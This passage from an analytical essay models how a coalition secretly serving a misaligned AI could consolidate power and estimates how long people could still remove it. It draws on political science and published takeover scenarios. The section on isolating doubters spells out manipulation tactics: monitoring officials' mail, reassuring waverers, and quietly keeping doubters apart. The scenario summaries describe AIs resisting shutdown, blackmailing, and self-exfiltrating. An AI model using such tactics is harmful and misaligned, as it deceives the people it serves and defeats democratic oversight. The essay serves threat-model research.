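| Steadies the health minister | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |

In each of the last three rows, the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. A poll of the ministers' general loyalty would hardly show the change.

This example makes the AI's task look easier than it would be, because each minister has a different threshold. If the thresholds were 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, two ministers would resign at once, and the AI would then have to persuade all four ministers with thresholds of 1 or 2 to stay. If it failed with one of them, three ministers would be gone, which is enough for the two with thresholds of 3 to resign as well. Among 112 members of parliament, several people would probably share each of the low thresholds, so one conversation would rarely be enough, but the AI could hold dozens at the same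 time.

### How long it takes to break a government

Coups usually succeed or fail within hours or days, because everyone with a gun has to choose a side at once. Popular movements can take anywhere from days to years.

| Case | Time from first open challenge to outcome | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted coup in Spain, 1981 | 18 hours | The king publicly opposed it |
| Attempted coup in the Soviet Union, 1991 | 3 days | Troops would not storm the Russian parliament |
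| Uprising in Romania, 1989 | 1 week | The army changed sides |
| Protests in Bangladesh, 2024 | 5 weeks | The army would not enforce a curfew |
| Revolution in Iran, 1978–79 | 13 months | Strikes spread and the army declared itself neutral |
| Solidarity movement in Poland, 1980–89 | Almost 9 years | The government agreed to a partly free election |

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who collects data on nonviolent campaigns, has put their average length at about three years. This is a rough guide, since outcomes vary widely with national context, according to Stockholm University's (2025) description of Ilker Kalin's research. If the coalition could consolidate its power in 45 months, a three-year campaign would need to begin by the ninth month to finish in time. Few people are likely to join a mass movement that early against a government they have just elected. But a later campaign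 could still be quick. Sheikh Hasina had been prime minister of Bangladesh for 15 years when the army declined to enforce her curfew.

Demonstrations matter partly because of what they lead other people to do. Boycotts and strikes often weaken a regime even more than huge crowds do, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). The blog post *How Popular Movements Achieve Regime Change* cites figures from Chenoweth and Maria Stephan showing that members of the security forces defected in more than half of the successful campaigns, and that such defections made success 46 times more likely. This must refer to odds, not probability, because multiplying any probability above about 2 percent by 46 gives more than 100 percent. Soldiers also desert governments that are losing anyway, so the defections did not cause all of those successes.

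*Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay) found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has fallen since 2001. Chenoweth's Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard reports that about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth 2024) notes that a movement in Bahrain failed although more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak, an exception to the well-known rule that governments cannot withstand a movement that 3.5 percent of the population has joined. Most successful mass movements never reached 3.5 percent.

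Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed the data behind the claim that nonviolent campaigns are much more effective than violent ones and found no clear basis for it. They found the estimates unstable, which is a good reason not to rely on precise success rates, but this does not show that peaceful campaigns fail.

The 90 percent figure is probably too pessimistic about opponents' chances in the coalition's first years. Many of those movements faced established autocracies, whereas the invented country would still have independent newspapers and the right to protest. As the coalition removed those protections, its opponents' chances would fall toward those movements' record.

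### Why allies become less dangerous with time

A ruler's own allies are the greatest threat to him early on, while they can still credibly threaten a coup. Svolik points out in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* that they see only part of what he is doing, so they may not notice in time that he is taking power from them.

In Svolik's later data on dictators between 1946 and 2008, coups removed 78 percent of those who lost power after one to five years in office. The share was 74 percent after six to ten years, 52 percent after 11 to 15, and 12 percent after 25 to 30.

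These figures are shares of all departures, not yearly risks. They would fall somewhat even if coups stayed equally likely, because older dictators die in office more often. But age cannot explain the whole drop. If the risk of a coup had stayed at 5 percent a year, the risk of leaving any other way would have had to rise from about 1.4 percent a year to 37 percent, which is implausibly high. The coup risk must therefore have been much lower for the long-serving dictators, though this is partly because the weakest rulers had already fallen.

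If the AI-backed coalition followed the same pattern, its own members would still be a danger to it after four years. By that point in his rule, Orbán already had the courts and election rules he wanted. The comparison is loose because Svolik's dictators faced armed rivals. Defection is safer for members of parliament, who can bring down a government with a vote, at least while votes still count.

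### How an AI could isolate people with doubts

The Shah and the tsar did not know how many of their supporters were pretending. An AI assistant might detect this from its users' mail and questions. If the finance minister had asked twice about the pension rules for former ministers, for example, it could reassure him before he spoke to anyone. The reassurance would mostly wear off within months, but it would only need to outlast a wave of resignations, which can be over in days.

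The AI could also keep doubters from finding each other. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois present a model by the political scientist Michael Chwe in which people who all want to rebel may still fail to, depending on who knows whom. Each of four people will rebel only if at least three of them do, and each knows only their own friends' views. If the friendships form a square, each person has two friends and knows that three people, including themselves, are willing. Yet nobody rebels, because each person worries that a friend's other friend may be unwilling, in which case the friend would stay at home. Moving one friendship so that three of the four all know each other is enough for those three to rebel.

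The AI could prevent that triangle from forming without changing anybody's mind. It might schedule two doubtful ministers for different trips, or draft a slightly cold reply when one invites the other to lunch. Neither would have reason to suspect interference.

But the AI could not easily conceal a public resignation. Once the health minister had resigned on live television, every colleague would know, and would know that the others knew. The AI would therefore have the most influence before the first person left. Its information would also get worse if members became suspicious, because they would start hiding their opinions from it, as people in Kuran's theory hide theirs from the government, while still being able to talk to each other in a corridor with their phones in another room.

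### What proof of the AI's role would do

Peru's president Alberto Fujimori had been in power for ten years when a video broke his coalition. In 2000 his party had won only 52 of the 120 seats in Congress, and his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, had been paying opposition members to change sides. On 14 September a television channel broadcast a video of Montesinos handing one of them cash. Two days later Fujimori announced new elections in which he would not run. By late November he was in Japan and Congress had dismissed him.

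Proof that the invented coalition was serving a misaligned AI could have a similar effect, because it would give all the members the same reason to leave on the same day. In the cabinet example, only the health minister resigned after the AI had steadied her colleague. If the proof lowered every other minister's threshold by one, all ten would resign. Some members may also trust the assistant mainly because their colleagues seem to, and Harris and Topaz point out that when people copy others because they assume those others know something, a little public information can end the copying.

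A video of a bribe is much easier to understand than a pattern of omissions across thousands of briefings, though. Members would want someone to tell them whether the evidence was sound, and many would be used to asking the assistant.

People also stay in movements after learning terrible things about them. In 1956 Khrushchev's account of Stalin's crimes became public, and Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary. Over the next two years, the British Communist Party lost only about a quarter of its members. A parliamentary majority is more fragile than a party. If a quarter of the coalition's members left, it would lose 28 seats, more than twice as many as it could lose and still keep its majority.

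How members responded would depend on why they had joined. The proof would remove the deceived members' reason for staying, but to leave they would have to admit that the AI had fooled them. The committee chair, for example, would have to explain why she killed the bill on shutting down unsafe AI. If 78 of the 112 members were in her position, fewer than one in six of them would have to leave for the government to lose its majority.

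Members who depend on the assistant might believe the evidence and still need its help to answer hundreds of emails by Friday. Opponents could make it easier for them to leave by having another company's system ready to do the same work. Otherwise, some would probably ask for an inquiry and keep using the assistant until the inquiry reported.

The prime minister's chief of staff, who had already guessed, would learn only that other people now know. That could be enough to make him leave, because the coalition might no longer be good for his career. A promise of immunity might persuade him to leave sooner and bring documents with him. Allies who had committed serious crimes for the coalition, or who really wanted the AI to win, would be much harder to persuade. Kuran notes that some of the Shah's supporters held out at great personal risk even after he had fallen.

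The proof would also become less effective over time. Rulers who survive their early years often replace independent allies with weaker people who owe them their positions, and an AI could guide appointments in the same direction. In the first year, most of the coalition's leading members might be people who would be horrified to learn the truth, but by the sixth, many of them might have been replaced by people who knew it and did not mind.

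### Replacing the people who could refuse

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a ruler could stop depending on people altogether. AI systems and robots could do the work of soldiers, civil servants and other workers while obeying a single person. A general strike would then have little effect, and the ruler could replace even the allies who had helped him take power.

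On AXRP, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where a military regime handed back power because too much of society would not cooperate with it. A regime with sufficiently capable AI might be able to stay in power without that cooperation. Davidson also argues that American soldiers are very loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of each other, which makes it hard for a president to use them in a self-coup. Robots would have whatever loyalties their makers gave them, and Davidson thinks current law might allow the makers to programme them simply to follow the president.

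The ruler might not need to control every machine. Davidson suggests that a plotter could succeed by secretly controlling 10 percent of them, if the other 90 percent were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. This follows from Singh's theory, since a coup looks successful when nobody resists it.

Full replacement by machines would close this route, because machines built to obey have no hidden doubts that a crisis could bring out. They would not change sides because the crowd was growing or a king had appeared on television. If they obeyed the misaligned AI, the coalition's human leaders would lose their power too. Forethought notes that a coup carried out with deceptively misaligned AI might succeed until the AI took power for itself. Allies who understood this would have good reason to leave before the machines arrived, although each might prefer that someone else leave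 first.

Partial replacement would also help the coalition. Suppose a country has 10,000 police officers, and the government needs 6,000 of them to keep order. It loses control if more than 4,000 refuse. If machines take over half of the necessary work, the government needs only 3,000 officers and could keep control even if 7,000 refused.

### How far replacement has gone by late 2026

No government is known to have replaced its army, police or courts with AI. Officials use AI for tasks such as drafting regulations and researching cases, but people still sign the documents and enforce the decisions. Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement in September 2025, but human officials still had to carry out the work around it.

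Automation has probably gone furthest on the battlefield. Drones now do much of the fighting in Ukraine, and a Ukrainian brigade reported in July 2025 that it had used only drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers. But people steer most of these machines remotely, and others load and repair them. Drone pilots are safer than infantry soldiers, but they can still refuse orders.

Forethought's scenario requires robots that could fully replace soldiers and AI far more capable than the systems available when the report came out in April 2025. AI has improved quickly since then, especially at work done on a computer, so a government could probably replace tax inspectors well before riot police. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1. Even cheap robots would need factories, batteries and spare parts. At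 500 robots a month, replacing 10,000 officers one for one would take 20 months. Faster planning by an AI would not shorten that without more factories.

Laws and institutions also limit how quickly machines can replace officials and police. German administrative law, for example, allows a fully automated decision only where legislation permits it and the decision involves no discretion. An ordinary parliamentary majority could relax that rule, but police unions, budget committees and the courts could object. A plan to replace the police with robots would also be hard to hide from the police, who could still refuse orders until the robots arrived.

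After most other workers had gone, the government would still need data-centre technicians, drone mechanics and the engineers who control access to the software. In Kuran's theory, a lieutenant in the capital matters more than a peasant in a remote village, and these workers would matter more than either. Fifty of them might stop, by refusing to work, what thousands of police officers could once have stopped, but the AI would then have only fifty people to watch and keep happy.

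## Estimating how long the window stays open

Nobody has seen an AI-backed coalition entrench itself, so any estimate of how long people could still remove one depends on assumptions. A calculation can illustrate which assumptions matter most, but it is not a forecast.

### A constant chance of removal

The simplest model uses two numbers. *W* is the length of the reversal window in years. The reversal rate, *h*, measures how likely the coalition is to lose power in any year while the window is open. If *h* never changes, the chance that somebody removes the coalition before the window closes is

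1 − e^(−*hW*).

If half of all such coalitions would fall within five years, *h* is ln 2 / 5, or about 0.14 a year.

| Length of the window | Chance of reversal if *h* = 0.14 | Chance of reversal if *h* = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 75% | 46% |
| 2 years | 24% | 12% |
| 6 months | 7% | 3% |

The assumption that half would fall within five years is loosely based on V-Dem's finding that the average reversed decline lasted five or six years. But only 46 percent of the declines that began in democracies reversed, and *h* would have to be about 0.06, as in the right-hand column, for that share to reverse within a ten-year window. However, V-Dem counts restored democracies, and a coalition can lose office without democracy being restored. The higher rate is a reasonable starting point, though perhaps an optimistic one.

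### When speed helps the coalition

The chance of reversal depends only on the reversal rate *h* multiplied by the window's length *W*. If an AI shortens the window by a factor of *k*, the coalition is safer only if the reversal rate rises by a factor of less than *k*.

For example, an AI might cut the window from ten years to two. If *h* stays the same, the chance of reversal drops from 75 to 24 percent. But if the haste makes the coalition four times as likely to fall in any given year, the chance falls only to 67 percent, so the coalition gains little. A fivefold rise would cancel the gain. Even a fourfold rise is a strong assumption, since half of all coalitions would then fall within 15 months.

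The rate could rise that much if opponents react to what the coalition does, and not just to how long it has been in office. Suppose it has to take ten controversial steps, such as enlarging the court, and each has a 5 percent chance of provoking a revolt that brings it down. The chance that at least one does so is 40 percent, whether the coalition takes ten months or ten years. Moving fast would only help it avoid some recessions and scandals.

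Persuasion would help the coalition. If the AI kept voters and allies content enough to halve *h*, the chance of reversal in a two-year window would fall to 13 percent.

### Elections on fixed dates

A constant rate treats every day as equally dangerous for the coalition, although voters can remove it only on election day. A better formula separates the two kinds of risk. Let *g* be the yearly rate at which courts or defections remove the coalition, *v* the chance that it loses an honest election, and *n* the number of elections before the window closes. The chance of reversal is then

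1 − e^(−*gW*)(1 − *v*)^*n*.

In the invented country, the coalition takes office just after an election and faces voters every 48 months. If *g* is 0.05 and *v* is 30 percent, the risk still averages about 0.14 a year over a full term, but it is spread much less evenly.

| Length of the window | Constant rate | Elections on fixed dates |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7% | 2% |
| 2 years | 24% | 10% |
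| 45 months | 41% | 17% |
| 50 months | 44% | 43% |
| 10 years | 75% | 70% |

An AI that shortened the window from 50 months to 45 would cut the chance of reversal from 43 to 17 percent. Shortening it by another 21 months would reduce the chance only to 10 percent. For a coalition that expects to finish just after an election, a small gain in speed could reduce the chance of reversal more than all the time the AI saves after that.

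### When one cause closes every route

If elections, courts and defections each had a 30 percent chance of removing the coalition, and they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 66 percent.

The three routes are probably not independent. Suppose there is an even chance that some common cause disables all of them, and that otherwise each works 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. Each route still has a 30 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from the 66 percent expected under full independence to 47 percent. If the routes always succeeded or failed together, it would be 30 percent, and the second and third routes would add nothing.

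Ignorance is one possible common cause. If judges, ministers and journalists all get their information from the same assistant, perhaps none of them will see a reason to act. Evidence might be scarce too. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies from keeping any data, so a company might have no record of what its system told officials.

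Automation could also close the window, even if no one cancels an election. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it weakens voting and the state's need for its citizens at the same time, and that pressure in one area spreads to others, since companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politics. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, lists society's dependence on AI and the loss of people who could refuse orders among the ways power could become impossible to contest.

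Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi how elections could continue without mattering. In her scenario, parties use biased AI systems to help choose their candidates, who compete over how generous state handouts should be. Voters, who are getting richer, go along with this while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. An observer who checked only whether the votes were counted honestly would find nothing wrong.

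Success by one route can also make the others more likely to succeed. A court ruling may give members of parliament a reason to desert, and a lost election may encourage the police to disobey. But one route has to work first, and a common cause could block them all.

If *c* is the chance that a common cause has disabled every route from the start, the formula becomes

(1 − *c*) × [1 − e^(−*gW*)(1 − *v*)^*n*].

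### Three cases

Three versions of the invented country illustrate the formula. In each, the next election is 48 months away and the coalition has a 30 percent chance of losing any honest election. A coalition run entirely by humans would need 60 months to consolidate power. As in the earlier calculation, an AI shortens the desk work but not the waiting, and the result is *W*. Replacing the 60 months with 48 (roughly what Orbán needed for the courts and election rules) or with 120 gives a range.

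| | AI persuades, people run everything | AI advises most officials and drafts most measures | AI has replaced much of the state's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of consolidation that is waiting | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Speed of the desk work | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 10 times faster |
| Yearly rate for courts and defections (*g*) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance that every route is disabled (*c*) | 10% | 30% | 60% |
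| **Central estimate of the window** | 54 months | 33 months | 11 months |
| **Range** | 43–108 months | 26–66 months | 9–23 months, or no window at all |
| **Chance of reversal, central estimate** | 40% | 17% | 4% |
| **Range** | 15–62% | 14–42% | 3–7% |
| **Last route to close** | Defections | Elections | Refusal by a few technicians |

While people still run everything, an AI can help its allies plan and argue, but those allies have to wait for votes and vacancies like any other government. The 10 percent chance that every route is disabled mostly accounts for the possibility of an early disaster, such as 22 opposition members giving the coalition its two-thirds majority in the first weeks. Voters get one honest election, at month 48. Defections would be the last route to close, because soldiers and police officers would still be human after the coalition had captured the courts and rigged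 the elections. The 60 months cover only the time needed to close the courts and elections, so the window would probably be somewhat longer than 54 months.

When the AI advises most officials, the coalition moves much faster, and the model doubles *g* because the haste would provoke more lawsuits and resignations. But the officials who might resist are the ones the AI knows best, and it could keep those with doubts from finding each other. Voters would still notice long hospital queues, and people would still count the ballots, so elections would be the last route to close. In the central estimate, that route closes at month 33, fifteen months before the next election.

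The window is shortest in a country where machines already do much of the state's work, because the coalition has few people to win over or replace. The 60 percent chance that every route is disabled includes the possibility that the machines would carry out only the coalition's orders from its first day, whatever a court or an electorate decided. In that case, the window would have closed before the coalition took office. Otherwise, the last people who could stop the coalition would be the technicians able to switch the machines off.

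All of these routes are domestic. Hadshar points out that foreign armies conquered Nazi Germany, and that the Soviet Union fell partly because rival countries outcompeted it. A foreign government that used a different AI might still pressure the coalition after the coalition's own citizens no longer could, so the estimate of 4 percent may be too low.

### Which assumptions matter most

In the middle case, where AI advises most officials, the central estimate of the chance of reversal is 17 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results.

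| Assumption | Central value | Values tried | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate for courts and defections | 0.10 | 0.025 or 0.40 | 5% or 47% |
| Time a human-run coalition would need | 60 months | 48 or 120 months | 14% or 42% |
| Share of that time spent waiting | 50% | 25% or 80% | 10% or 37% |
| Date of the first election | Month 48 | Month 24 | 33% |
| Chance that every route is disabled | 30% | 60% or 0% | 10% or 24% |
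| Speed of the AI's desk work | 10 times faster | Unlimited or 2 times faster | 15% or 22% |
| Chance that voters remove the coalition at an election | 30% | 10% or 60% | 17% either way |

The estimate depends most on how willing judges, members of parliament and officials are to act, partly because the values tried for this span the widest range, from a quarter to four times the central value. Nobody has measured this willingness for a coalition backed by AI, so a narrower range would be hard to justify.

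Raising the AI's speed at desk work from twice that of people to infinitely fast lowers the chance of reversal by only seven percentage points, because half the time is spent waiting. The share of time spent waiting, which a coalition can often reduce, has a much larger effect. Much of the large effect of the second and third assumptions comes from the election. At 120 months, or with 80 percent waiting, the window stays open just long enough for the election to take place.

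How voters feel doesn't affect the chance of reversal in this case, because the coalition has finished before they vote. But if people still run everything, raising the chance that the coalition loses an election from 10 to 60 percent raises the overall chance of reversal from 25 to 61 percent.

If AI has already replaced much of the staff, no single change helps much. Even if courts and defectors were four times as likely to act, the chance of reversal would be only 13 percent. People in that country would have needed to keep more humans in key jobs before the coalition took office.

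### Published scenarios with dates

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has published several detailed stories about how AI could gain power. The windows in these stories are mostly much shorter than those in the three cases.

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In September 2027, its researchers find signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against them, and in October somebody leaks their memo to the press. In one of the scenario's two endings, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a more capable successor, Agent-5, which serves Agent-4's aims and which the company starts using internally in November. By December, Agent-5 is talking to cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress, most of them for hours a day. *AI 2027* calls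 December "probably the last month" in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. The AI does not openly turn on them until mid-2030.

So the window closes one or two months after Agent-5 enters use, and about two and a half years before anybody is attacked. The AI closes it with advice, favours and the occasional threat of blackmail, and at first it has no robots. In the story, humans could probably still "pull the plug" in December if they tried, but they lose the will to try. According to the scenario's summary, the government has become so captured by the AI that it is "very unlikely to shut it down".

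The exact date the window closes is debatable. A scandal or a failed project might have changed officials' minds in the spring of 2028, when people still controlled the weapons and the power supply. By the end of that year, factories run by the AI are producing a million robots a month, and changing officials' minds would help much less. A more cautious reading of the same story would put the end of the window between December 2027 and late 2028.

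The window closes so early because Agent-5 skips most of the work of consolidation. It doesn't need to enlarge a court or redraw a district if the people who could use the courts and elections against it already trust it. In the formula, the AI succeeds mainly by raising *c*, the chance that every route is disabled, and saves little time on laws and appointments. The three cases might therefore be too optimistic about a very persuasive AI.

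Rival AI systems could keep the window open longer. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the earlier story in two ways. Two competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The government has a competitor's model test Agent-4, and the president orders a shutdown within weeks of the leak. But Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. In November it makes itself free for anyone to download and contacts leaders in several dozen countries, telling them that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. Over a dozen governments start using it within weeks.

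Even then, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over at only 10 percent, and in December they settle for a secret deal that gives them three-quarters of outer space. Kokotajlo comments that the sequence feels a bit too fast and optimistic, although similar things often happen in the group's war games. The story is mainly useful for showing a weakness in single-country estimates. Even if one government removes an AI within weeks, the same AI can still win over another government that has fewer alternatives.

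The forecast dates have already moved later. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* places superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in 2030 if governments do nothing to delay it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, give the end of 2028 as his median estimate for when AI will fully automate AI research. A delay of a few years would not by itself lengthen the window, because its length depends on how fast events move once the AI is capable enough.

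Kokotajlo also told the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, that society will change much more slowly than the speed of AI suggests, because humans still think at their usual pace. AI assistants would speed people up somewhat, so he expects the pace of change to fall in between. This is a good argument against windows of a month or two, because officials would need time to try a new adviser, come to rely on it and stop listening to the people who distrust it. In *AI 2027*, nearly all of them do so over a single winter, but they have a strong motive because they think China will overtake them if they hesitate.

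### When a human is behind the plot

The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* assumes that AI does what its developers intend and that a human misuses it. In July 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. In August he has an unmonitored AI secretly train the company's systems to be loyal to him. The government sets up an oversight committee later that year, but by then the AI is persuasive enough to talk the committee's members out of seizing more control. In early 2028 the president effectively closes the rival American projects and gives their computing power to OpenBrain. That November, one of the chief executive's allies wins the presidency. The chief executive becomes a special adviser and replaces the other advisers one by one.

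The story describes him as being in an "essentially winning position" from August 2027. His ally would take office in January 2029. If the window is measured from that day, as it was for the invented coalition, it would have closed 17 months before it opened. The group's members put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming AI itself does not take over.

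Alex Kastner, who wrote the scenario, suspects that it may not require superhuman political skill. An AI as good at politics as the best humans might already have a good chance of succeeding if it also knew what everyone wanted and could influence them all in a coordinated way. An assistant that advised most officials would come close to that description. If so, the central estimates of a 33-month window and a 17 percent chance of reversal might both be too high.

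The chief executive has advantages that a misaligned AI would lack. He already has power and prestige, which Kastner thinks the scenario should perhaps have emphasised more. He briefs officials every week, can order employees to switch off the monitoring systems, and can hold office. A misaligned AI would have to get access through the work people gave it, as Agent-4 does by running OpenBrain's cybersecurity, or through a human with such powers. That would probably take longer, and people might notice.

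Investigators would find it harder to gather evidence against a misaligned AI than against a chief executive. The chief executive would have given an order, and the employees who gave him access could testify about it. A misaligned AI might have acquired its goal by accident during training, so there would be no order to find and possibly no accomplice. The AI Futures Project thinks governments could prevent secret loyalty to a chief executive considerably more easily than they could prevent misalignment. In the model, a lack of evidence would lower *g* and raise *c*, and both changes favour the coalition.

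The two plots could also be hard to tell apart. According to the scenario, a chief executive using a loyal AI would look basically the same from outside as an AI using a chief executive until it no longer needed him. If he discovered in time that the AI was using him, he would have a strong reason to turn against it, and he might be one of the few people who still knew how to shut it down.
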